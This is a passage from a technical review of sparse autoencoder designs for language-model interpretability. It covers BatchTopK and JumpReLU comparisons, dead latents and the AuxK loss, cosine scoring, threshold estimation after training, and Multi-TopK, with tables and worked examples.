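BatchTopK and JumpReLU match closely in *SynthSAEBench*. Mismatched sparsity levels complicate the Gemma results but not this comparison, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso automatically adjusted JumpReLU's penalty during training to reach a target L0.

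### Replacing the activation function after training

Yin and colleagues compared the old designs mainly to test a new one. Their rational SAE replaces the fixed activation function with a ratio of two polynomials with learned coefficients, and sets negative outputs to zero. All latents share the function, so it adds only 20 parameters to the SAE. Training starts from an existing SAE and continues for 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the original training, with a penalty that keeps L0 near its original value.

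The gain could come from the extra training rather than the new function, so a control run kept the function frozen at its starting shape. The results below are for Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents.

| Starting SAE | L0 | Original error | Extra training, function frozen | Extra training, function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
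| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For ReLU, the learned function accounts for 93% of the improvement. It began as an ordinary ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero during training, which made it close to JumpReLU. This short period of training, in which the weights could also adapt to the function, closed about 80% of the gap between ReLU and TopK at L0 values of about 40 and 80. The refinement experiment, which corrected activation values but kept the selection and dictionary frozen, closed only part of ReLU's gap.

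The TopK SAE had less room for improvement. Its frozen version uses a fixed threshold, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens, yet its error was almost the same as with exact TopK selection. A variable count therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement, at least when it is introduced late in training. On GPT-2 Small, the full method reduced the error of a TopK SAE released by OpenAI (32,768 latents, k = 32) by 9%. That experiment had no frozen control, so the extra training may explain some of the reduction.

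Yin and colleagues also prove that the best rational SAE is at least as good as the best ReLU SAE at any L0, because a ratio of polynomials can reproduce ReLU exactly once negative outputs are set to zero. Under further assumptions, they show an advantage over TopK of at least gk − c√k, where g and c are constants that depend on the SAE. The disadvantage of replacing TopK's selection with a shared threshold grows as √k and the benefit of better activation values grows as k, so the bound guarantees an improvement only when k is large enough. With 4,096 latents, the measured gains over TopK grew with k, from 0.6% at k = 20 to 13.3% at k = 640. The experiments did not include BatchTopK.

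### Many seeds, and noise before selection

Few reconstruction comparisons report how much results vary between training runs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) reports results from 13 random seeds for each of its main configurations. The language model had a single layer and 512-dimensional activations, and the SAEs had 2,048 latents and k = 256. BatchTopK explained 95.1% of the variance, JumpReLU 92.1% and TopK 90.0%. JumpReLU was slightly less sparse, with an L0 of about 270. The explained variance typically differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between seeds, so the ranking isn't due to chance.

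BatchTopK left half as much variance unexplained as TopK, but the setting is unusual. The budget of 256 active latents is half the dimension of the activations, well outside the range where Gao and colleagues' formula holds. The TopK SAE also selected about three-quarters of its latents less than a tenth as often as it would have if it used them all equally. The size of BatchTopK's advantage may be different at k = 32 on a larger model.

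Baker and Li mainly studied the variational SAE, which adds random noise to each pre-activation before selecting latents. They hoped the noise would push the dictionary towards more general features, but it disrupted the selection. In a trained TopK SAE, the typical gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations was 0.0001, while the smallest noise their method allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained and evaluated SAEs at several noise levels and used the Jaccard index to measure how far two passes over the same token agreed on which latents to select. The index is the number of latents selected in both passes divided by the number selected in at least one. Random selection would give 0.067.

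| Rule | Variance explained, no noise | Smallest noise | Largest noise | Jaccard index, smallest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90.0% | 74.9% | 25.2% | 0.29 |
| BatchTopK | 95.1% | 76.9% | 24.6% | 0.21 |
| JumpReLU | 92.1% | 78.5% | 34.0% | 0.71 |

With noise, JumpReLU had the best reconstruction and BatchTopK lost most of its lead over TopK. At the smallest noise level, BatchTopK kept 80.9% of its noise-free score and TopK kept 83.2%. JumpReLU's L0 drifted from the target of 256 to as low as 122 and as high as 331, which partly explains its low score at the largest noise level. TopK and BatchTopK held L0 fixed but changed which latents they used. These SAEs were trained with the noise, so the results show that BatchTopK's advantage depends on how the SAE is trained. They don't measure how an SAE trained without noise would respond to a slightly altered activation.

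Implementation details can affect reconstruction nearly as much as the selection rule. In TopK-style SAEs with an added penalty on squared activations, Baker and Li found that two implementation differences lowered explained variance from 84.6% to 82.8%, a drop nearly as large as the gap between JumpReLU and TopK in the table. The implementations differed in the starting distribution of the decoder weights and in whether they removed the part of the gradient that points along each decoder column. Removing this part of the gradient made no measurable difference in an ordinary TopK SAE, so its effect depends on the rest of the training setup.

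BatchTopK's score also depends on whether it is measured during or after training. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applied a version of the method to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, with one budget shared across all of the model's layers. Unexplained variance was 26.98% during training with batch selection and 29.04% afterwards, when a threshold for each latent replaced it. The thresholds were biased upwards, and the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289. JumpReLU missed its target sparsity and did worse than BatchTopK despite using more latents, with 32.17% unexplained variance at 452 active latents. The change after training doesn't transfer directly to SAEs with one global threshold, but it is a reason to report BatchTopK's error and L0 with the threshold in place.

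### Lower error and better latents

Lower error at equal L0 means that an SAE reconstructs activations more accurately with the same average number of latents, but its latents may not correspond better to the model's features. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, though they expected BatchTopK's latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed on synthetic data that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary can reconstruct activations less accurately than a wrong one.

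Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example on language models. They reconstruct somewhat worse than BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they did best on five of eight measures, mainly those that test whether latents detect known concepts and keep separate concepts apart. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trained them on the same data, in the same order and with the same settings as the SAEBench collection, so differences in training setup are unlikely to explain the results.

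A large reduction in error can also leave other scores nearly unchanged. One of the ReLU SAEs that Yin and colleagues improved had 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 160. Its error on Pythia-160M fell 35%, from 2.12 to 1.38. Classifiers that used all of its latents to predict labels such as the topic of a news article had an average accuracy of 93.69% before the change and 93.71% after. Because each classifier could combine thousands of latents, this test would not show whether individual latents had become more or less meaningful.

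## Dead latents and the auxiliary loss in training experiments

In the comparison of TopK and JumpReLU on Pythia-160M, most of TopK's lead with the largest dictionary came from having more live latents. Selecting latents by rank makes it easy for them to die, but TopK SAEs avoid this mainly by using an auxiliary loss called AuxK and starting training with matched encoder and decoder directions.

### How a latent dies

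If k = 32 and a latent never ranks above 40th on any token, TopK sets all its pre-activations to zero, so the latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. This happens even if the pre-activations are all positive, in which case an ordinary ReLU SAE would keep using the latent. The selected latents keep learning, which tends to raise their pre-activations on the kinds of token where they already fire and makes it harder for other latents to be selected.

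A dead latent can return by chance. Its pre-activations depend on the centre b_dec, which changes throughout training, and its competitors' pre-activations sometimes fall.

Latents are more likely to die in wide dictionaries because each one gets a smaller share of the selections. On GPT-2 Small, the number of tokens needed for convergence grows only as m^0.6, so the average number of selections per latent over a whole run falls as m^−0.4, or about 24% for each doubling of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must break at some width, since otherwise each latent would get almost no training signal.

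The learning rate also seems to affect how many latents die. Gao and colleagues noticed, but did not test systematically, that lower rates left fewer latents dead and that lowering the rate during a run reduced the number. One possible reason is that a large update can move an encoder direction so far that its latent no longer ranks high on any token.

Researchers had two earlier methods for reviving dead latents. Resampling gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training, usually pointing them at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. "Ghost grads", which Jermyn and Templeton of Anthropic described in January 2024, adds a loss that gives dead latents a gradient by training them to predict the reconstruction error.

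### How AuxK works

AuxK is similar to ghost grads but chooses dead latents with the TopK rule. With the typical settings of Gao and colleagues, it adds the following to a training step:

```
D = latents that have not fired in the last 10 million tokens

for each activation x in the batch:
    e        = x − x_hat               # what the live latents missed
    A        = the 512 latents in D with the largest p
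    z_aux[i] = p[i] if i is in A, otherwise 0
    e_hat    = W_dec z_aux

loss = average of ‖x − x_hat‖² + (1/32) × average of ‖e − e_hat‖²
```

The pre-activations p and the reconstruction x_hat come from the ordinary TopK step. Ten million tokens is about 76 training steps at a batch size of 131,072 tokens and about 2,440 at 4,096. Gao and colleagues set the number of dead latents used in the auxiliary loss to a power of two near half the activation dimension, which gave 512 for GPT-2 Small.

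Let q = e − ê be the part of the residual that the dead latents also miss. If e is treated as a fixed target, the gradients for a dead latent i in the set A are

gradient for dᵢ = −(2/32) zᵢ q

gradient for wᵢ = −(2/32)(dᵢ · q)(x − b_dec)

These have the same form as a live latent's gradients, with q in place of the residual r and an extra factor of 1/32.

Suppose k = 2, the offsets and the centre are zero, and x = (3, 0.5, 1). Two live latents have directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and activations 3 and 0.5, which leaves the residual e = (0, 0, 1). A dead latent has decoder direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a pre-activation of 0.2, so it ranks third. Its prediction of the residual is ê = (0, 0.12, 0.16), and the auxiliary error is 0.12² + 0.84² = 0.72. With a coefficient of 1/32, this adds 0.0225 to the main squared error of 1.

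Here d · q = 0.6 is positive, so the encoder direction moves towards x. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the pre-activation on this token from 0.2 to about 0.238. If nothing else changes, 11 updates take it above 0.5. The latent then replaces the weaker of the two live latents, the main squared error drops from 1 to 0.39, and the main loss trains the latent in place of the auxiliary loss.

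The factor of 1/32 probably slows revival much less in practice than in this example. Gao and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient over recent steps. A latent that has been dead for some time gets its whole gradient from the auxiliary loss, so Adam largely cancels any constant factor in that loss. This may be why their training was not very sensitive to the auxiliary loss coefficient. They also normalised the auxiliary error separately for each token, because the size of the residual changes during training.

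AuxK increases training compute by only about 10%, because the encoder has already computed every pre-activation. At large scale, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

If a ReLU were applied after the selection of dead latents, a latent with a negative pre-activation would have z_aux = 0 and get no gradient even if it were one of the 512 selected. This would matter mainly when few dead latents remain, because when hundreds of thousands are dead, the 512 largest pre-activations are almost certainly positive.

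Other losses can also reach unselected latents if they are applied before the selection. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a TopK SAE on the image and text activations of vision-language models. One of its losses matches phrases to image regions using the pre-activations of all latents, before TopK and ReLU, so the gradient also reaches latents with negative pre-activations. But the loss squares the pre-activations before averaging them, so −2 counts the same as 2. Strengthening the response of a latent at −2 therefore pushes it further below zero, which would not help it get selected.

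### Crediting the recipe or the selection rule

Gao and colleagues tested two ways to reduce dead latents, AuxK and matched starting directions, on GPT-2 Small with about 2 million latents and k = 32. Without either, up to 90% of latents died in this setting. With one or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the improvement to using both together.

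A calculation with one latent suggests why matching the encoder and decoder directions helps. Let d be the latent's unit-length decoder direction, and set the centre to zero. Adding the latent with activation z to the reconstruction of an input x changes the squared error by z² − 2z(d · x). If the encoder direction matches d, then z = d · x and the error falls by z². If the encoder direction is random and unrelated to d, then d · x averages zero whatever z is, so the error rises by z² on average. The gradient then weakens the encoder's response, and the latent may stop being selected before its decoder direction becomes useful.

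Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead. This is a small share for an SAE of that size, but it amounts to more than a million latents.

The ReLU, gated and ProLU baselines in the same paper had about as few dead latents as TopK, or fewer, so these results don't show that TopK keeps more latents alive than other designs. The baselines had their own countermeasures. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues resampled the baselines' dead latents four times during training. On the GPT-4 models, they instead increased the L1 coefficient gradually over the first 5% of training. TopK lost most of its latents without its own countermeasures, so its low number of dead latents is due more to the training recipe than to the selection rule.

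The rational SAE experiments by Yin and colleagues also point to the recipe, though less clearly. Their extra training used an auxiliary loss whether the activation function was frozen or learned. The table gives the percentage of latents in the 4,096-latent Pythia-160M SAEs that fired at least once during evaluation.

| Starting SAE | L0 | Live at the start | After training, function frozen | After training, function learned |
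|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 76.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 81.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| TopK | 160 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

TopK started with the most live latents, but JumpReLU caught up with extra training, even though its activation function barely changed. The extra training helped the ReLU SAE much less until its activation function could also change. The activation function therefore affects how easily latents revive, even if TopK selection isn't necessary to keep them alive.

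### Dead latents at small and large k

With a smaller k, the SAE selects fewer latents per input, so more latents should die. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, provide a direct test from medical search. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage or query with one vector. The passages came from a collection of 244,600 medical texts, and BGE (1,024 numbers per text) and Gemini (3,072) produced the embeddings. They also trained the SAEs to give queries sparse codes close to those of relevant passages. Every SAE started with matched encoder and decoder directions, and those in this table were trained without AuxK.

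| Embedding and number of latents | k | k as a share of all latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 9,216 | 64 | 0.7% | 2,713 (29.4%) |
| Gemini, 9,216 | 128 | 1.4% | 1,296 (14.1%) |
| BGE, 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 167 (5.4%) |
| Gemini, 9,216 | 256 | 2.8% | 374 (4.1%) |
| BGE, 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 36 (1.2%) |
| BGE, 3,072 | 256 | 8.3% | 30 (1.0%) |

For both embeddings, fewer latents die as k grows. But k alone doesn't predict how many die, since k = 64 leaves 5.4% dead with BGE and 29.4% with Gemini. Across all six rows, the percentage of dead latents falls as k divided by the total number of latents rises. This ratio is the fraction of inputs for which the average latent is selected. Six results from two embeddings are too few to establish a law, but they fit the idea that latents die because they are selected too rarely. *SynthSAEBench* also reports more dead latents at L0 = 15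 than at higher values, which fits the same idea.

Bouchacourt and Brison added AuxK to the Gemini SAEs, applying it to latents that had been silent for a whole pass over the data. The number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64 and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128. These are averages over three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±116 and ±153, so they don't show that AuxK works better at the smaller k. The SAEs without AuxK also had matched directions, so those alone were not enough to prevent dead latents. The definition of a dead latent is strict, covering only those that fired on none of the training passages or queries.

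A TopK SAE in the rational SAE experiments seems to contradict the trend. Yin and colleagues compared two SAEs from the SAEBench collection, both for Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, and found that 99.5% of latents were live at k = 160 but only 23.3% at k = 640. A small evaluation sample could miss latents that rarely fire, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between SAEs with the same dictionary size.

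The dimension of the activations probably explains more. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so k = 640 is 83% of that. The SAE has about 950 live latents, and if it uses 640 of them on each token, the average live latent fires on two-thirds of tokens. A small set of dense latents fills nearly all of the k slots. Gao and colleagues saw similar dense latents at k = 512 on GPT-2 Small, whose activations also have 768 dimensions.

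For comparison, an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, had 97.3% of its latents live with the same 4,096 latents and k = 640. High rates of dead latents aren't specific to TopK. On Pythia-160M, a JumpReLU SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 640 had only 1.7% of its latents live, or roughly 1,100.

Latents may therefore die for two reasons. At small k, there are too few selections for every latent to learn, and when k approaches the dimension of the activations, a few dense latents can reconstruct almost everything. AuxK may be less effective in the second case, because the live latents leave little for the dead ones to learn. The TopK SAE at k = 640 recovered 99.9% of the language model's loss. *Size Doesn't Matter* describes AuxK as part of the SAEBench recipe, so these latents probably died despite it. Confirming this explanation would require varying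 k and the auxiliary loss separately.

### Cosine scoring when every latent is alive

SAEs with no dead latents can still differ greatly in how well single latents match known concepts, as a comparison in *Size Doesn't Matter* shows. Activations with large norms have an advantage in selection. The paper argues that latents for content are therefore selected too rarely to develop, while latents that respond mainly to norm come to dominate the dictionary.

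The proposed remedy changes the pre-activation to

sᵢ(x) = e^b ‖x − b_dec‖^a cos(x − b_dec, wᵢ) + b_enc,i

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the centred input and the encoder direction. The scale b and the exponent a are learned. When a = 0, only the angle matters. When a = 1, the score is the usual inner product, up to a constant scale. With a = 0.26, making the input ten times as long multiplies the first term by 1.8 instead of 10.

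Fixing the exponent a at zero made training collapse. The decoder must reproduce the activation at its full length, but a score based only on angle gives it no information about length. The paper therefore tests a learned exponent, either shared by all latents or separate for each one.

The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, and 500 million tokens of web text. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, and all used BatchTopK with k = 80 and AuxK. The results in the table are averages over three seeds, though the paper does not say whether this applies to the dead-latent figures.

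| Measure | Inner product | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Dead latents | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned exponent | none | 0.258 | 0.076 on average |

The accuracies are averages over eight sparse probing datasets. The cosine SAEs did much better than the ordinary SAE at detecting languages and programming code. Without those two tasks, the version with an exponent per latent was still 9.1 percentage points ahead. The ordinary SAE was 3.5 points better on sentiment, perhaps because activation length carries information about sentiment.

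The paper also looked at latents in each dictionary that had no close counterpart in the other. These latents fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest quarter in the ordinary SAE, and 4.7 times as often in the cosine SAE. This supports the claim that many of the ordinary SAE's live latents respond mainly to length.

Reweighting the loss so that long and short activations influenced training equally barely narrowed the gap in probing accuracy, which suggests that the scores themselves are responsible. The advantage also remained under other selection rules, at 5 to 7 points with TopK and 12 to 14 with AbsTopK. Without offsets, an activation's length can't change the ranking within a token, so the gain under TopK must have another source, such as the encoder offsets, the fixed length of the encoder directions or the effect of length on training.

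Better probing did not make the latents easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each of 1,000 latents per SAE, and a test then checked whether the description predicted when the latent fired. The descriptions passed for 20.1% of latents in the ordinary SAE, 21.3% with a shared exponent and 19.2% with an exponent per latent.

Some of the paper's other claims are less well supported. It presents the small learned exponents as evidence that training favours direction over length, but the exponent started at zero in the main runs, so training moved it part of the way towards the inner product. The paper also reports that the ordinary SAE reconstructed the longest quarter of activations at 9.5 times their true length, with a variance explained of −184, where 1 is perfect. This is hard to reconcile with the overall variance explained of 0.77, unless the two figures were computed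 on different data or averaged differently.

The same paper shows that AuxK can fail. In one variant, the researchers normalised the input but let the encoder directions vary in length. A latent could then rise in the ranking just by having a longer encoder direction, and nothing in the loss limited that length. After 50 million tokens at layer 27, 93% of the latents were dead. Variable encoder lengths can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues also used them with normalised inputs and had few dead latents. One difference is that they also normalised the reconstruction target.

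In a separate comparison, tripling the ordinary SAE's dictionary raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%. *Size Doesn't Matter* takes this as evidence that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the ordinary SAE's poor probing scores. But the larger dictionary still had about 41% more live latents (10.6% of three times as many latents, versus 22.6% of the original), so some of the extra capacity was used. Both dead-latent rates are far above the 0.0% in the main experiment. A shorter run could explain the difference, since the paper used 2 to 50 million tokens for its smaller experiments.

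### What revived latents contribute

Reconstruction suffers when most of a dictionary dies, but reviving the last fifth of one may matter much less.

In the control run for JumpReLU, Yin and colleagues revived about 770 latents, raising the share of live latents from 81.0% to 99.9%. The squared error fell by less than 1%, and cross-entropy degradation rose from 0.116 to 0.118. The squared error would probably have fallen more if the revived latents had been as useful as the others. On GPT-2 Small, error falls roughly as m^−0.26, where m is the number of latents. If the same rule held here, the increase in live latents would have reduced the error by about 5%. The revived latents had at most 20.5 million tokens to learn from, so they might have contributed more after longer training.

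The TopK SAE with k = 640 shows a similar pattern. After training with a learned activation function, all of its latents were live instead of 23.3%, but its error fell only from 0.15 to 0.13. On a ReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the same method reduced the error by 69% even though the share of live latents fell from 75.2% to 72.1%.

The number of live latents also depends on how long a latent must go without firing before it counts as dead. If a latent fires independently on one token in a million, the chance that it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens is about 0.005%. If it fires on one token in 10 million, the chance is 37%. AuxK may therefore treat a very rare latent as dead when it is working correctly, and train it to predict what the other latents missed, which could pull it away from its own concept.

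Latents that rarely fire can be among the most informative. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast, a weather forecasting model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, each with its own activation. In an SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 32, one latent followed tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. It had an F1 score of 0.48 as a cyclone detector, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a perfect cyclone latent would fire about 80 times less often than the average latent.

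Such a latent would still fire about 1,000 times in 10 million well-mixed activations, so AuxK would not flag it. But GraphCast's training data has one snapshot every six hours, and 10 million activations cover only about 61 days. If an SAE were trained on the snapshots in order, a latent for a winter pattern could go that long without firing each summer. Shuffling the activations avoids this problem.

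MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. This SAE's latents were active too, and some followed daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data itself contains those cycles. But the most active ones mainly marked particular regions of the globe and corresponded much less to weather phenomena than those from the trained model.

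## Changing the selection rule after training

Researchers can change the rule that selects an SAE's latents after training without changing its weights. BatchTopK requires this change, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, because batch selection makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch, as in the three-token example. Running batch selection on a single sentence would also force an average of exactly k latents per token, however little the sentence contained. BatchTopK SAEs therefore switch to a global threshold.

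Other changes are optional. A TopK SAE can also use a fixed threshold, and either type can run with a larger or smaller k than it was trained with.

### Estimating the global threshold

Bussmann and colleagues take a number of batches, record the smallest positive activation that BatchTopK keeps in each, and average these minima:

θ = average over batches of the smallest positive activation kept

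The SAE then sets every activation below θ to zero. Estimating θ from a single batch would be noisier, because each batch has its own cut-off. This cut-off corresponds to the separate multiplier for each batch in *Priors in Time*.

Suppose the smallest kept activations in two batches are 2.0 and 1.6, so θ, their average, is 1.8. A single token with pre-activations of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.7 then keeps two latents. It would keep one with the first batch's cut-off and three with the second's.

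Averaging the minima doesn't guarantee an average L0 of k. Suppose BatchTopK kept two activations in each batch, 2.5 and 2.0 in the first and 3.0 and 1.6 in the second. The first batch also had values of 1.9 and 1.85 just below its cut-off, while the second had nothing else above 0.5. Averaging the minima gives θ = 1.8, which keeps four activations in the first batch and one in the second, for a total of five instead of four. A threshold of 1.87 would keep four. With thousands of tokens per batch, the cut-offs should differ much less, so the error should be smaller.

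Two other methods target L0 directly. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, choose the threshold at which the average number of active latents equals k. *BatchTopK*, the forum post that introduced the method of the same name, suggested replacing batch selection during training with a running estimate of the right threshold. The estimate would target the 1 − k/m quantile of activations, where m is the number of latents. For k = 32 and m = 12,288, 0.26% of activations exceed this value.

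The threshold seems to vary little between random seeds. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) estimated it as the average of the minima on held-out batches, with k = 32. In its experiment on adversarial training, the "standard" SAE had thresholds of 0.785, 0.783 and 0.787 for three seeds, and the "robust" SAE had thresholds of 0.741, 0.742 and 0.743. The seed changed the threshold by about 0.5% at most, but the two SAEs differed by about 6%, so each SAE needs its own estimate.

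### Running averages during training

Several implementations estimate the threshold during training instead of afterwards. After each batch, they update a running average, usually of the form

new θ = β × old θ + (1 − β) × smallest activation kept in this batch

If θ is 1.8 and the new batch has a minimum of 2.0, then β = 0.9 updates θ to 1.82 and β = 0.999 updates it to 1.8002. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) batches, which is 10 for β = 0.9 and 1,000 for β = 0.999. Averaging over more batches smooths out differences between them, but it also includes cut-offs from older versions of the weights.

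*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses a decay of 0.999 and starts the threshold schedule at step 1,000, when the learning rate has finished warming up. With about 2,048 tokens per batch, the average covers roughly two million tokens. The Kempner Institute's documentation page *Batch TopK SAE* lists a default momentum of 0.9 for the Overcomplete library. The library replaces batch selection with the running threshold when the user puts the SAE into evaluation mode. The page also defines the budget as a total for the whole batch, so a user who wants an average of 50 latents per token in batches of 4,096 tokens would have to set it to 204,800.

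Example code by Stevens stores the threshold in the same way, starting at zero. If the threshold is still zero outside training, the code uses an ordinary ReLU. An SAE whose threshold was never updated would therefore run without an error, but every latent with a positive pre-activation would be active.

SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs. According to Decode Research, this lets them work consistently on any batch size. A JumpReLU label on a saved SAE therefore doesn't show whether it was trained with a sparsity penalty or a fixed budget.

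### L0 on other text

A fixed threshold no longer keeps L0 at k. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK SAEs with k = 20 had an average L0 of 19.0 on Pythia-160M and 19.7 on Gemma 2 2B. Two related designs with the same k averaged between 19.1 and 19.9. All six averages are below 20, which is consistent with slightly high thresholds, though the paper does not explain the gap. The drop in *Cross-Layer TopK* was much larger, but that method sets a separate threshold for each latent.

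L0 can drift further on text that differs from the training data. If the lone token's pre-activations were all 10% larger, at 2.64, 2.09 and 1.87, all three would exceed the threshold of 1.8. If they were 10% smaller, at 2.16, 1.71 and 1.53, only one would. In both cases, TopK would keep the same latents as with the original values.

Differences in preprocessing could have the same effect. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* left the first position of each text out of its training data. Activations at that position can have much larger norms, so if a user later includes it and the SAE doesn't normalise its inputs, far more than k latents may be active there.

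A higher L0 on new text may be appropriate because the text may contain more features, but it may also result from larger activations. L0 alone can't distinguish the two. Bussmann and colleagues did not test how L0 changes on text from other sources, so anyone comparing SAEs on a new collection of text should measure L0 there instead of assuming that it equals k.

### The cost of replacing TopK with a threshold

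Balagansky and colleagues measured how changing only the selection rule affects reconstruction. They trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 64 on Gemma 2 2B and evaluated each SAE twice, once with TopK selection for each token and once with a fixed threshold that gave the same average L0. Switching from TopK selection to the threshold reduced the TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511, so its unexplained variance rose by about 5%. The same switch increased the BatchTopK SAE's explained variance by 0.0013.

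Balagansky and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ways of running an SAE. The 0.66-percentage-point drop for TopK is small, but it is several times the typical difference between seeds that Baker and Li found with a different model. The BatchTopK figure compares the threshold with TopK selection, which that SAE did not use in training, so it doesn't measure what BatchTopK loses when a threshold replaces batch selection. That loss is probably small when the cut-off barely varies between batches.

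Gao and colleagues found a related pattern when they replaced TopK selection with a fixed threshold after training. At equal average L0, the threshold gave the same error as TopK below the training L0 and a higher error above it. This is probably because a threshold lets some tokens use many more latents than average, including latents that were never active together on such tokens during training. In BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token already varies during training, so switching to a threshold changes less.

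### BatchTopK and JumpReLU thresholds

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK's global threshold with JumpReLU's per-latent thresholds at different L0 values. BatchTopK's threshold was much higher and fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents fire. As L0 rose, JumpReLU's average threshold increased and its thresholds varied more from latent to latent.

JumpReLU thresholds can rise along with L0 because whether a latent fires also depends on its encoder offset. With threshold θ and offset b, a latent fires when the inner product of the centred input and its encoder direction exceeds θ − b. If θ rises from 1.0 to 1.3 while b rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the inner product needed to fire falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the offsets increased with L0, and they suggest that the higher thresholds may partly cancel the effect of that increase.

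The offsets varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK's threshold gets no gradient during training, because it is the cut-off that the ranking produces. The JumpReLU SAEs followed a recipe from Anthropic that passes gradients through the thresholds to the other weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that this lets JumpReLU coordinate its thresholds with its encoder, while BatchTopK has to rely on the offsets.

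An offset is an imperfect substitute for a separate threshold. Raising a latent's offset by 0.3 makes it fire as if its threshold were 0.3 lower, but also adds 0.3 to its activation whenever it fires. JumpReLU can change the threshold without changing the activation. This could help explain why JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK at high L0 in the same paper, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test this by giving BatchTopK a learned threshold for each latent.

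The gap between the two designs' thresholds is harder to interpret than the trends. BatchTopK's decoder columns had length one. If the JumpReLU columns were longer, a smaller activation would make the same contribution to the reconstruction, and JumpReLU's thresholds could be lower for that reason alone.

### Using a different k after training

Gao and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs with one value of k and evaluated them with others. They were testing for a progressive code, in which the latents with the largest activations give a rough reconstruction and each further group improves it. Such a code would let someone choose k after training.

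The TopK SAEs had this property only up to about the k used in training. Squared error kept improving slightly beyond that point, as Makhzani and Frey had also found, and then became much worse. Gao and colleagues interpret this as "some sort of overfitting" to k.

The error can rise even though the extra latents have positive pre-activations. An extra latent with activation z and decoder direction d reduces the error only if z is less than twice d · r, where r is the residual. This follows from the same calculation as for a single latent at the start of training, with r in place of the input. With z = 1, the error falls by 0.4 if d · r is 0.7 but rises by 0.4 if d · r is 0.3. A latent's pre-activation depends on the whole input, including parts that other latents have already reconstructed. On a given token, training adjusts the activations of the top k latents so that they reconstruct the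 input together, but it doesn't adjust the activation of the latent ranked k + 1. Adding many such latents can reconstruct the same part of the input several times.

Raising k above its training value harmed the language model's predictions less than would be expected from the squared error. Gao and colleagues found a close relationship between squared error and the increase in the model's loss among SAEs with the same L0 and different dictionary sizes. That relationship did not always hold when they changed k after training, so squared error is a poor measure of how much such a change harms an SAE's performance.

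For ReLU SAEs, training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes gave better results than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. One reason may be that a weaker penalty shrinks activations less, and selecting latents afterwards makes the code sparse without shrinking the remaining activations further.

### Training for two budgets with Multi-TopK

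Gao and colleagues' remedy for the overfitting is Multi-TopK, which adds a second reconstruction loss:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

Here L(k) is the squared error when each token uses its k largest pre-activations. For k = 32, the SAE reconstructs each activation twice, once with 32 latents and once with 128. The second reconstruction's error has an eighth of the weight in the loss, and it gives the latents ranked 33rd to 128th a gradient they wouldn't get from the first.

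This was enough to produce a progressive code at every k tested. It also nearly eliminated the difference between TopK selection and a fixed threshold, so the SAE could use either a constant or a varying number of latents per token without losing accuracy.

This approach gives slightly higher error at the original k than ordinary TopK training does. Leo Gao has therefore recommended training a separate SAE for each k of interest, although one adjustable SAE would be convenient when nobody knows which k gives the most interpretable latents.

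### One SAE for every budget up to K

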